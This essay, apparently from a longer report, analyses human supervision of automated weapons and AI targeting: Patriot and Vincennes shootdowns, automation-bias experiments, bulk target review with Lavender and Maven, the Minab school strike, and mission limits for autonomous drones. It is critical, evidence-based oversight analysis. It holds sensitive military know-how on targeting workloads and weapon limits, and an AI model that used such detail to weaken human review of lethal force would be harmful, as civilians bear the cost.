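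In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Ding (2024) traces the shootdowns to how the military buys systems and develops software. This is compatible with Hawley's account, in which designers automated most of Patriot's work and left the rest to the operators without checking that people could do it. Both explanations place little blame on individual operators and suggest that a verifier should examine the supervisor's task long before a crew uses the system.

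### Why most alerts can be false

The nine ballistic missiles arrived in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alerts. One that recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile would produce four false alerts for each real one, so 80% of its alerts would be false even though it classifies 99.9% of objects correctly.

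| Friendly aircraft that the software mistakes for missiles | False alerts per real missile | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 4% |

In the actual war, the batteries fired two mistaken shots in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. The coalition had about 60 batteries, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per encounter between an aircraft and a battery was much lower. Two million such encounters would put it at one in a million, the rate suggested earlier for the drone gun, even though almost a fifth of the batteries' engagements were mistakes.

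The ratio also determines how far operators should trust an alert. In a heavy attack, with 100 missiles and 400 friendly aircraft in the sky, a classifier that mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile would produce only 0.4 false alerts for 100 real ones, so operators would be right to accept nearly every alert. The Defense Science Board observed that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited attacks like this but were a poor match for Iraq in 2003. A tester who measures only the classifier's accuracy would find no difference between the two situations, because the software behaves the same way in both.

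### The changes after the second loss

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units in Iraq, barred them from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that there is often no time to get permission when a ballistic missile is on its way. The rule prevented nearly every mistaken shot but allowed a very high rate of wrongful vetoes. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm those vetoes would have done.

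The Army's later changes were more selective. It added oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. It also tried a larger command post, modelled on those of Aegis warships, so that decisions would no longer be made by two people in a van. But when Hawley and his colleagues observed a test of new Patriot software in 2006, mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

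### The USS Vincennes, 1988

Crews can also make the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that the crew had misread data from the ship's Aegis system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed it was descending at the speed of a fighter. The captain fired two missiles when it was nine miles away. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported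 that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed to rule out an attack.

Some later writers, including Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The newspaper's summary of the investigation mentions only altitude, speed and bearing. The difference matters because a clearer display might keep a crew from misreading an altitude but would not keep it from overruling a correct identification.

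Either way, the formula for supervision needs another term when people can fire as well as veto. If people order a wrong shot in a fraction h of the cases where the machine is right, the total rate of wrong shots is

e(1 − c) + h(1 − e)

Suppose the machine errs once in 1,000 engagements, the supervisor catches half of these errors, and h is one in 2,000. The total error rate is then almost exactly one in 1,000, so supervision has not reduced it. Limiting the person to a veto avoids the errors counted in h, but it also prevents the crew from firing at a real attacker that the software has missed.

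### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems the machine does not report. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. Patriot is the standard military example of automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion.

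*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, and decided whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

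People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% predicted chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures combine changes made after right and wrong advice, so they measure people's willingness to follow AI rather than how often it misled them. The participants also had good reason to listen to advice, because they had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than chance.

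In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. The 95% interval for the cadets was wide, from 4.4% to 12.1%.

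Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44% of the time, about as often as the public. This probably overstates the cadets' aversion to AI advice, because the rate seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds. About 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, which suggests roughly 519 of the easier ones did, and the rejection rate is based on 516 rounds.

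A cleaner measure counts only cases in which a person was right at first and changed to a wrong answer on the machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among people examining medical images, traces this measure to an earlier review. It is close to what a verifier of weapons systems needs, because it separates mistakes the advice caused from mistakes the operator would have made anyway.

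Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the cadets' better results do not prove that military training works. The cadets had scored 77% in practice, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment, and they answered three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar. They changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so the experiment may partly measure how people treat any second opinion.

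Other research suggests that effort and motivation matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies of AI explanations that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. When experts did something resembling their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

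This is encouraging, but the Patriot crews were also doing their real work, with lives at stake. We can't tell from a count of 13 studies how often trained operators catch errors. The experiments with aircraft pictures are also unlike a watch at an air defence screen. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes and the AI was wrong about half the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas a Patriot operator may see no error for months.

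Laboratory research since the 1940s has found that people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them within about half an hour. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to examine the shootdowns described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Very reliable machines make this worse. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

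Improving the machine can therefore make its supervisor less effective. Suppose engineers cut the machine's error rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and the supervisor, who now rarely sees an error, catches 50% of them instead of 90%. The rate of uncaught errors falls only from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. A tester who assumed the supervisor still caught 90% would have expected one in 10,000.

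### Training and planted errors

The Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", because crews drilled only on routine attacks have never had to disagree with the software. But completing the training is poor evidence that it has worked. According to Hawley, the unit in the 2006 Patriot test had completed its training events beforehand without meeting its performance objectives. Testing a poorly prepared crew may make a good system look bad. Testing a hand-picked crew creates the opposite problem, because the soldiers who replace it will not match its catch rate.

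Testers can plant errors to measure how often crews catch them, which can also keep crews alert. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. If one in 20 simulated engagements contains a planted error, a crew that handles 100 engagements a day sees five of them, and testers have the 299 they need within 60 days.

However, that figure applies to crews who expect an error in every twentieth engagement. To measure how they behave when errors come once in 1,000 engagements, testers would have to space the errors that far apart, which would take the same crew 2,990 days. A navy that relies on a catch rate measured with frequent errors therefore has to keep planting them after it fields the weapon.

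Planting false targets on a live weapon's screen is risky. A planted missile could trigger a real launch, as a false track did in 2003, or an operator could dismiss a real missile as another test. Disconnecting the launchers first prevents an accidental launch, but then the crew knows it is in an exercise, and the weapon can't defend anyone during it. Crews can instead alternate between a live screen and a simulator during the same shift, though testers would still have to show that people behave the same way at both.

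### Showing uncertainty and forcing a delay

A display could show the software's estimate of the probability that a track is a missile, instead of labelling it "missile". For this to help, the estimate has to account for the mix of friendly and enemy traffic in the sky. The classifier that mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile should show near certainty during a heavy attack, but in Iraq in 2003 it should have shown about 20%. Somebody would have to keep the traffic estimate up to date, and the enemy has an interest in making it wrong.

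Operators also respond to claims about a machine's reliability, even when those claims are unjustified. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, although the description had no bearing on whether its advice was right. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people check the machine's output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For Patriot's operators, a direct link to another radar would probably have been more useful than a confidence percentage, which can be high even when the underlying data are false.

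The Tornado case gives better support for forcing the crew to wait before firing. The British inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. The delay would have given the radar more data, which would have helped even if the operators had not used the time to think. It is less clear whether extra thinking time reduces automation bias, because the studies reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* found conflicting effects of time pressure.

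A delay is most dangerous when the alert is real. In the earlier example of a ship under missile attack, the crew has about 18 seconds to decide, or 11 if it wants time for a second shot. A compulsory five-second wait would use up nearly half of those 11. Testers can estimate the benefit of a wait by replaying recorded tracks of friendly aircraft and noting how long the software takes to correct each wrong label. If it corrects most of them within two seconds, a two-second hold could prevent many mistaken shots while taking little of the crew's time. If it usually takes 15 seconds, the ship doesn't have time to wait.

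## Approving targets in bulk

Staff who approve strikes on depots, barracks and bridges can run out of time if software proposes targets faster than they can examine them, even though they seldom face deadlines as short as those of a crew under missile attack.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 333 hours of work a day, so 14 reviewers have to be on duty at all times, which requires 42 people working eight-hour shifts with no days off. If each review takes 20 seconds, one person can finish the day's list in under six hours. In both cases the armed forces can truthfully say that a person approved every target.

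### Why a full workload shortens reviews

Fourteen reviewers are only just enough, because targets don't arrive evenly and some take much longer to review than others. Consider one reviewer who is busy for a share ρ of the time. If targets arrive at random and reviews average 20 minutes but vary widely, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

20 minutes × ρ / (1 − ρ)

If a reviewer is busy half the time, each target waits an average of 20 minutes for review. The average wait rises to three hours when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and to 33 hours at 99%. Waits grow this way because a reviewer can't use the idle time in a quiet hour to review targets that arrive later, and one who is almost always busy has little spare time to catch up.

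A team that shares one queue does better, but its delays grow just as suddenly. For 1,000 targets a day, the long-run averages are:

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review begins |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100% | No limit: the backlog grows by 64 targets a day |
| 14 | 99% | 2 hours 54 minutes |
| 15 | 93% | About 12 minutes |
| 16 | 87% | About 5 minutes |

With 15 reviewers, a 5% increase in targets more than triples the wait, to 42 minutes. A team of 16 is idle 13% of the time, which keeps the queue short, though a manager might consider the team overstaffed.

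Hiring a fifteenth reviewer would shorten the three-hour wait, but so would shortening the reviews. If the 14 reviewers take 18 minutes per target instead of 20, the average wait falls to seven minutes. Few people would notice the missing two minutes, and reviews could be shortened again the next time the software gets faster. Over time, they could shrink from 20 minutes towards 20 seconds without anybody deciding that they should.

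### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation of such reviews concerns the first months of the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. The investigation, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

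One of them said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. They did this even though the army knew that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, including selecting people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

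The 10% error rate reportedly came from intelligence staff who checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. A sample that size gives a useful estimate. If they checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate was probably between 7% and 14%. It is less clear how the checkers knew who was a militant. If they relied on the same phone records and files as the software, they would have missed any errors those sources caused.

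The software marked 37,000 potential targets, according to Guardian reporting summarised in *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover). If the 10% error rate applied to all of them, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking a target's sex would remove very few of these mistakes, because it catches only women whom the software has marked as men. If it caught one error in 20, the error rate would fall from 10% to 9.5%.

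The Israeli military disputes this account. It acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, designed to help human analysts rather than replace them. It called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact", according to an article in The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the officers are anonymous and the military has not released its review records. The article argues that the case matters either way, because the reviews were either inadequate for the number of targets or too poorly documented for anyone independent to confirm that they were adequate.

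### Maven in the war with Iran

The American Maven Smart System puts much more of the targeting process on one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video. A user can select the target, compare the aircraft and missiles that could reach it, and order the strike without leaving the program. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, using about 20 people where the cell had used more than 2,000.

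*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day, in the campaign that began on 28 February 2026. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools turn work that took hours or days into seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. In testimony to Congress in May, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), wrote of AI-enabled warfare that "the question now is not whether it works". None of these statements gives an error rate or the time that people spent on each target. The Pentagon and Palantir, the company that builds Maven, declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how the system had performed in the war.

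CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. These figures do not show how many targets were new. American planners had presumably listed many Iranian bases as targets long before the war, and staff could have reviewed these fixed sites in the weeks before it began.

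Such software may improve reviews by leaving more time for analysis. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, a 20-minute review includes 36 seconds of analysis. A reviewer who finds everything on one screen could spend five minutes thinking and still finish sooner. Without software, nobody would look at most of the data. One satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that an analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

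The benefit depends on whether commanders use the time saved to give reviewers more time or to approve more targets. Collecting data can also be useful in itself, because an analyst who has to search four systems may notice that two of them disagree.

Recognition errors also give the reviewer more to catch. Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. In bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since then, so these numbers are probably out of date, but nobody has published newer ones.

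Thorough review looks feasible even at the pace of the Iran campaign. At 340 targets a day, 20-minute reviews would take about five people on duty around the clock. Four-hour reviews would take 57, plus a few spares, which is still far fewer people than worked in the 2003 cell.

### Agent Network

The number of proposals may soon rise again. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, the set of software agents mentioned earlier. Its first uses include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. In May, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* had said the aim was to embed agents in command systems like Maven.

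According to the official press release, quoted by Defense One (2026), the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. That would keep a human in the loop, but it doesn't limit how many decisions the human faces in an hour. A commander who picks one of three options on a screen also hasn't seen the options the agents discarded or the reports they left out. To check these claims, a verifier would need to know how many proposals each reviewer receives and whether the reviewer can open the evidence behind them.

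### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Other counts range from just over 150 to more than 170.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. An unnamed official said that a preliminary American assessment also found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House dismissed the mission's work. According to Airwars, as of June the United States had not admitted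 harming civilians and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

No official investigation has published its findings on the cause. The Pentagon began a full inquiry in March. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the release would be delayed, though officials had described the inquiry as all but complete months earlier. The Pentagon appears not to have released the report since. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force it to hand the report over.

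Most public information about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises the fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation that draws on more than two dozen current and former officials. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. Commercial satellite images showed separating walls by about 2017, and a football field and bright paint a year later. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database.

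The New York Times had earlier found that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. If the images dated from about 2019, they should have shown the football field, so either they were older or somebody overlooked it.

Accounts of AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Iran have changed. In March, Semafor reported that humans, not AI, were to blame, and officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Sources later told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

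These accounts are compatible. People failed to update the database, and some of the people who used it may have relied on a check that the supplier says was never its job. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out, the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The reporting also doesn't establish that reviewers without Maven would have caught the mistake, since they would have started from the same wrong entry.

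Workload also seems to have mattered. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, officials told Bloomberg that preparing targets once took staff hours but now took minutes. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. The deadline came from the order for an overwhelming first assault, since the building was a fixed target that had been there for years.

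Even rare stale entries are dangerous when targets are approved in bulk. If one entry in 1,000 is out of date, a list of 13,000 targets contains 13 wrong sites.

### What a meaningful check contains

A reviewer first needs to see the sources behind a proposed target as well as its label. Three reports that a place is a barracks count as one piece of evidence if all were copied from the same database. The reviewer should be able to open the original image or intercept and trace each claim to its origin.

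Each claim also needs a date, and the faster a target can move or change, the more recent the claim must be. A building can keep the same shape after its use changes. A simple rule might block approval of any building without an image from the past 30 days. Software can enforce that rule, but a person still has to look at the image.

The reviewer then has to find out which civilians are likely to be at the target at the planned hour. A school is full in the morning and empty at night, so the decision to approve a target can depend on the time of the strike. At Minab, this check was the job of the teams that the Pentagon had cut.

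Finally, the check needs confirmation from a source the software did not use. At Minab, that source could have been a commercial satellite image or the school's own public presence.

An article in The Cove suggests a script a unit might use to put some of this into practice. The operator would read out the software's confidence, the model's name and the origin of the data, and the commander would have to acknowledge each item. Riskier strikes would need a second authority. A legal officer would ask five questions, beginning with whether the evidence identifies a lawful target independently of the AI. Nobody appears to have tested these proposals. In the article's scenario, the legal officer has 30 seconds, or six seconds per question. The script suits planned strikes better, where the officer can wait for an answer.

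Commanders can also divide the review time unevenly. With the 333 hours of the first example, reviewers could spend five minutes on each of 900 warships, radars and launchers far from any town, and more than two and a half hours on each of the other 100 targets. This depends on sorting the targets correctly, because a school listed in a database as a military site might get only five minutes of review.

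After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies. Such a tool could check every entry every night, which no staff could do, but it needs access to the system where an analyst's note is stored. Until someone publishes how many known errors it catches, reviewers have no basis for relying on it.

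### How an auditor can recognise a formality

An auditor can start with the time spent on each case, which the software probably already records. If the rules require a reviewer to open four documents and the typical review lasts 20 seconds, the reviewer isn't reading them. Averages can mislead, because a few three-hour reviews hide hundreds of very short ones. The auditor can learn more by checking whether difficult cases take longer than easy ones and whether reviews get shorter as the queue grows.

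The rejection rate is informative only alongside the software's error rate. If a share e of the proposals is wrong and reviewers reject a share r of all proposals, they catch at most

r / e

of the errors, even if every rejection is correct. Reviewers who reject 1% of the proposals from a system that is wrong 10% of the time catch no more than a tenth of its mistakes. To estimate e, the auditor can give a random sample of proposals to a separate team with fresh sources and plenty of time.

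| What the auditor finds | Why it may indicate a formality | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very short reviews | Reviewers don't read the evidence | Software collected the evidence beforehand |
| Almost no rejections | Reviewers approve everything | The proposals are nearly all correct |
| Fewer rejections on busy days | Reviewers hurry when the queue is long | Busy days bring easier targets |
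| Missed planted errors | Reviewers don't notice mistakes | The planted errors were unfairly hard |

Planted errors are the most direct test, and are safer here than on an air defence screen because hours may pass between an approval and the strike. An auditor could insert ten false cases into each day's 1,000 proposals, and a separate program could remove them before the list reaches anyone who assigns weapons. Two people should confirm the removal, since a planted clinic left on the list could be attacked. At ten a day, reviewers would see enough planted cases in three days to catch 29 in a row, which would support a claim of a 90% catch rate.

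The planted cases have to resemble the errors that matter. A hospital labelled "tank" tests very little. A better test of whether reviewers look beyond the first screen would be a former barracks with a label that was once correct, a clear old photograph, and a recent note in another system recording its change of use. If reviewers approve it, the auditor needs to know whether they could have opened the other system, because more time and better training won't help reviewers who can't see the note.

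## Setting the limits of an attack before it starts

A commander who launches a weapon that finds its own targets has no target list to review, unlike staff who approve targets in bulk. As Anews points out, the commander may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when or where. But the commander can decide beforehand what kinds of target it may attack, in what area, for how long, and how many times, and what conditions must make it stop.

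The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN expert group known as the GGE on LAWS, includes limits of this kind. Under the draft, people should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, unless it can disable itself, and the weapon should not be able to make significant changes to its own mission settings. The report the group adopted in September 2026 seems less complete. In a machine-generated transcript of a meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France lists limits on a weapon changing its own settings among the points that still need work, and Panama regrets the loss of some practical guidance on human control.

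### Two missions with the same error rate

Two hypothetical missions show what such limits can do. In the first, a warship's commander expects a missile attack and switches on an automatic gun for 30 minutes. The gun may fire up to eight times, only at objects within ten kilometres that approach faster than 300 metres a second, and the crew can stop it by pressing a button. Airliners cruise at about 250 metres a second, so the minimum speed excludes them, but it also prevents the gun from firing at slower missiles. On average, one friendly fighter an hour falls within the range and speed limits.

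In the second mission, a commander sends a drone with 20 small missiles to search for military lorries over 100 square kilometres of farmland beside a town. The search lasts 24 hours, and jamming cuts the drone's link soon after launch. About two previously unseen civilian vehicles per square kilometre come into view each hour.

Suppose that both weapons mistake one harmless object in 1,000 for a target. If r harmless objects appear per square kilometre per hour, the area is A, the search lasts T hours, and the weapon mistakes each object with probability p, the average number of mistaken attacks is

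r × A × T × p

For the drone, this is 2 × 100 × 24 × 0.001 = 4.8 mistakes. The gun encounters one friendly aircraft an hour in its whole sector, so a half-hour mission gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, or one mistaken shot in 2,000 such missions. The two weapons are equally accurate, but the drone makes nearly 10,000 times as many mistakes per mission because it encounters nearly 10,000 times as many things it could mistake for a target.

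The drone's commander can reduce the number of mistakes by tightening the limits:

| Change to the drone's mission | Civilian vehicles inspected | Average mistaken attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 | 4.8 | 99% |
| 25 square kilometres instead of 100 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Two hours instead of 24 | 400 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Both of these | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Only tracked rocket launchers, which it confuses with one civilian vehicle in 50,000 | 4,800 | 0.1 | 9% |
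| No more than one attack | Up to 4,800 | 0.6 | About 60% |

The last row assumes that the drone would also come across an average of three real military lorries in the 24 hours.

Searching a smaller area or for less time proportionally reduces both mistaken attacks and correct ones. With 4.8 mistaken attacks for every three correct ones, about 60% of the attacks hit the wrong vehicle. Searching a quarter of the area leads to a quarter as many attacks of each kind, so that share stays the same. To lower it, the commander has to choose a better place, such as a road that civilians no longer use, or a target that is harder to confuse with anything else.

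A time limit also determines how outdated the commander's information can become. A car driving at 50 kilometres an hour crosses the drone's search area in about 12 minutes, so by evening almost all the vehicles there will have arrived after the commander set the limits. If residents start leaving the town at noon, the drone may encounter ten times as much traffic as the commander expected. The ship's commander, by contrast, can check the radar picture before switching on the gun and keep watching it afterwards.

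The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting these weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Something that is a target only because of how the enemy uses it can stop being one before the weapon arrives. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. Lorries borrowed by soldiers pose the same problem, but a missile approaching a ship does not, because it has no civilian use.

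A limit on the number of attacks caps the total harm but doesn't make the first attack more likely to be right. A stopping condition works only if the weapon can detect that it has been met or someone can signal the weapon. The ship's crew can press the button when a helicopter pilot calls. The drone can respond to its clock, its position and the number of missiles it has left, and a run-time monitor can enforce limits on all three. But the drone can't detect that people are leaving the town, or receive a signal that they are.

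### Why control in advance depends on verification

The drone's commander can't make any more decisions after the link fails, so any human judgment about the attack has to come before then. How good that judgment is depends on what the commander knows about the weapon. If tests had shown that the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, the commander could have worked out that the drone would almost certainly hit civilians during the search, and cancelled the search.

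Now suppose the manufacturer claims that the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100,000 for a target, when the true rate is one in 50. A careful commander who relies on the claim will expect a mistaken attack in about one mission in 20. But the drone will mistake about 96 civilian vehicles for targets in a single day, and will probably fire nearly all of its 20 missiles at them. Although the commander chose the area, the time and the target, they did not control what the drone attacked.

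Human control exercised in advance therefore depends on verification. The ICRC calls requirements for testing, predictability and reliability "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, similarly describes users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key component of meaningful human control.

One objection is that commanders have always used weapons whose exact effects they could not foresee. A gunner who fires at a hill 20 kilometres away doesn't know where each shell will land, but relies on tests in which armies fired many shells to learn how widely they scatter. Those tests are also a form of verification, and they are easier than verifying the drone because a shell's path doesn't depend on what it meets along the way.

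Commanders can also learn from experience. A crew that has used a weapon on 50 missions without an accident knows something that no test report contains. But by the formula for trials without a failure, that record shows only, at 95% confidence, that the accident rate on similar missions is no more than about 6%. It shows even less about a mission near a different town.

Others would say that a commander who launches an unverified weapon is still responsible for what it does. The December 2025 draft supports this, since it rules out transferring responsibility to machines. But holding commanders responsible for a weapon doesn't give them control over it. A court could convict the drone's commander of recklessness because nobody could have known what the drone would do. Punishment might make the next commander more careful, but that commander would still need test results to predict how a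 weapon will behave.

### How far tight limits can replace testing

A commander who trusts a weapon less can give it less to do. To keep the average number of mistaken attacks below m, the drone's error rate must be below m / (r × A × T). Showing this at 95% confidence takes about

3 × r × A × T / m

trials without a failure. If the commander accepts an average of one mistaken attack in ten missions, the full search requires about 144,000 trials. A two-hour search of 25 square kilometres requires about 3,000. Making the mission 48 times smaller makes the testing 48 times smaller too, which could turn an impossible programme into an affordable one.

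Sometimes the limits alone are enough to prevent mistaken attacks. If the navy has emptied the airspace around the ship, the gun cannot hit a friendly aircraft even if its software treats everything as a missile. Engineers then have to verify only that the gun stays within its sector, stops firing when its time runs out and responds to the stop button. This is a good argument for using autonomous weapons at sea, in deserts and in other places that a force can keep empty.

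The same approach fails near the town, because in populated areas, limits tight enough to replace verification also remove most of the reason for using the weapon. Suppose the commander knows nothing about the recognition software and therefore assumes that the drone will attack every vehicle it sees. To keep the average below one civilian vehicle attacked per 100 missions, the commander would have to confine the drone to a square about 220 metres wide for six minutes. Anyone who can locate a military lorry that precisely could probably select it before launch and would not need a weapon that searches.

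Limits also depend on information that someone has to check. The figure of 3,000 trials assumes that two new civilian vehicles appear per square kilometre per hour. On a market day there may be 20, and the testers would then need ten times as many trials. The enemy can also increase the civilian traffic around its lorries by moving them onto a busy road.

Limits also cannot show that the ship's gun stops missiles. That requires separate trials, such as the 59 used to support a claim that it stops 19 missiles out of 20.

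Attacks on people are the hardest to limit in this way. Limits on area and time don't help a weapon recognise that a soldier has just dropped his rifle. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. Its concern covers wounded and surrendering fighters as well as civilians. Even in an isolated trench at night, with no civilians present, soldiers can surrender, and the weapon would have to recognise that they had.

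### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", lets commanders exercise judgment in advance. The government white paper on the standard calls "appropriate" a flexible term and explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. Someone who sets an area, a duration and a target type has made most of those decisions.

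This flexibility is useful because it can allow a crew under missile attack to use the automatic gun and still require a person to approve a strike on a bridge. A rule that required a person to approve every shot would forbid the gun just when the crew needed it. But a verifier cannot determine from the standard alone whether the drone's commander exercised enough judgment. One lawyer could accept the 24-hour search because a person chose the limits, and another could reject it because nobody could know who would be driving through the area that evening.

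The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make the phrase more specific in a text it endorsed on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The text keeps the phrase but adds that operators must be able to supervise the weapon and intervene or terminate its operation. The weapon must also have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would make the existing review process law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

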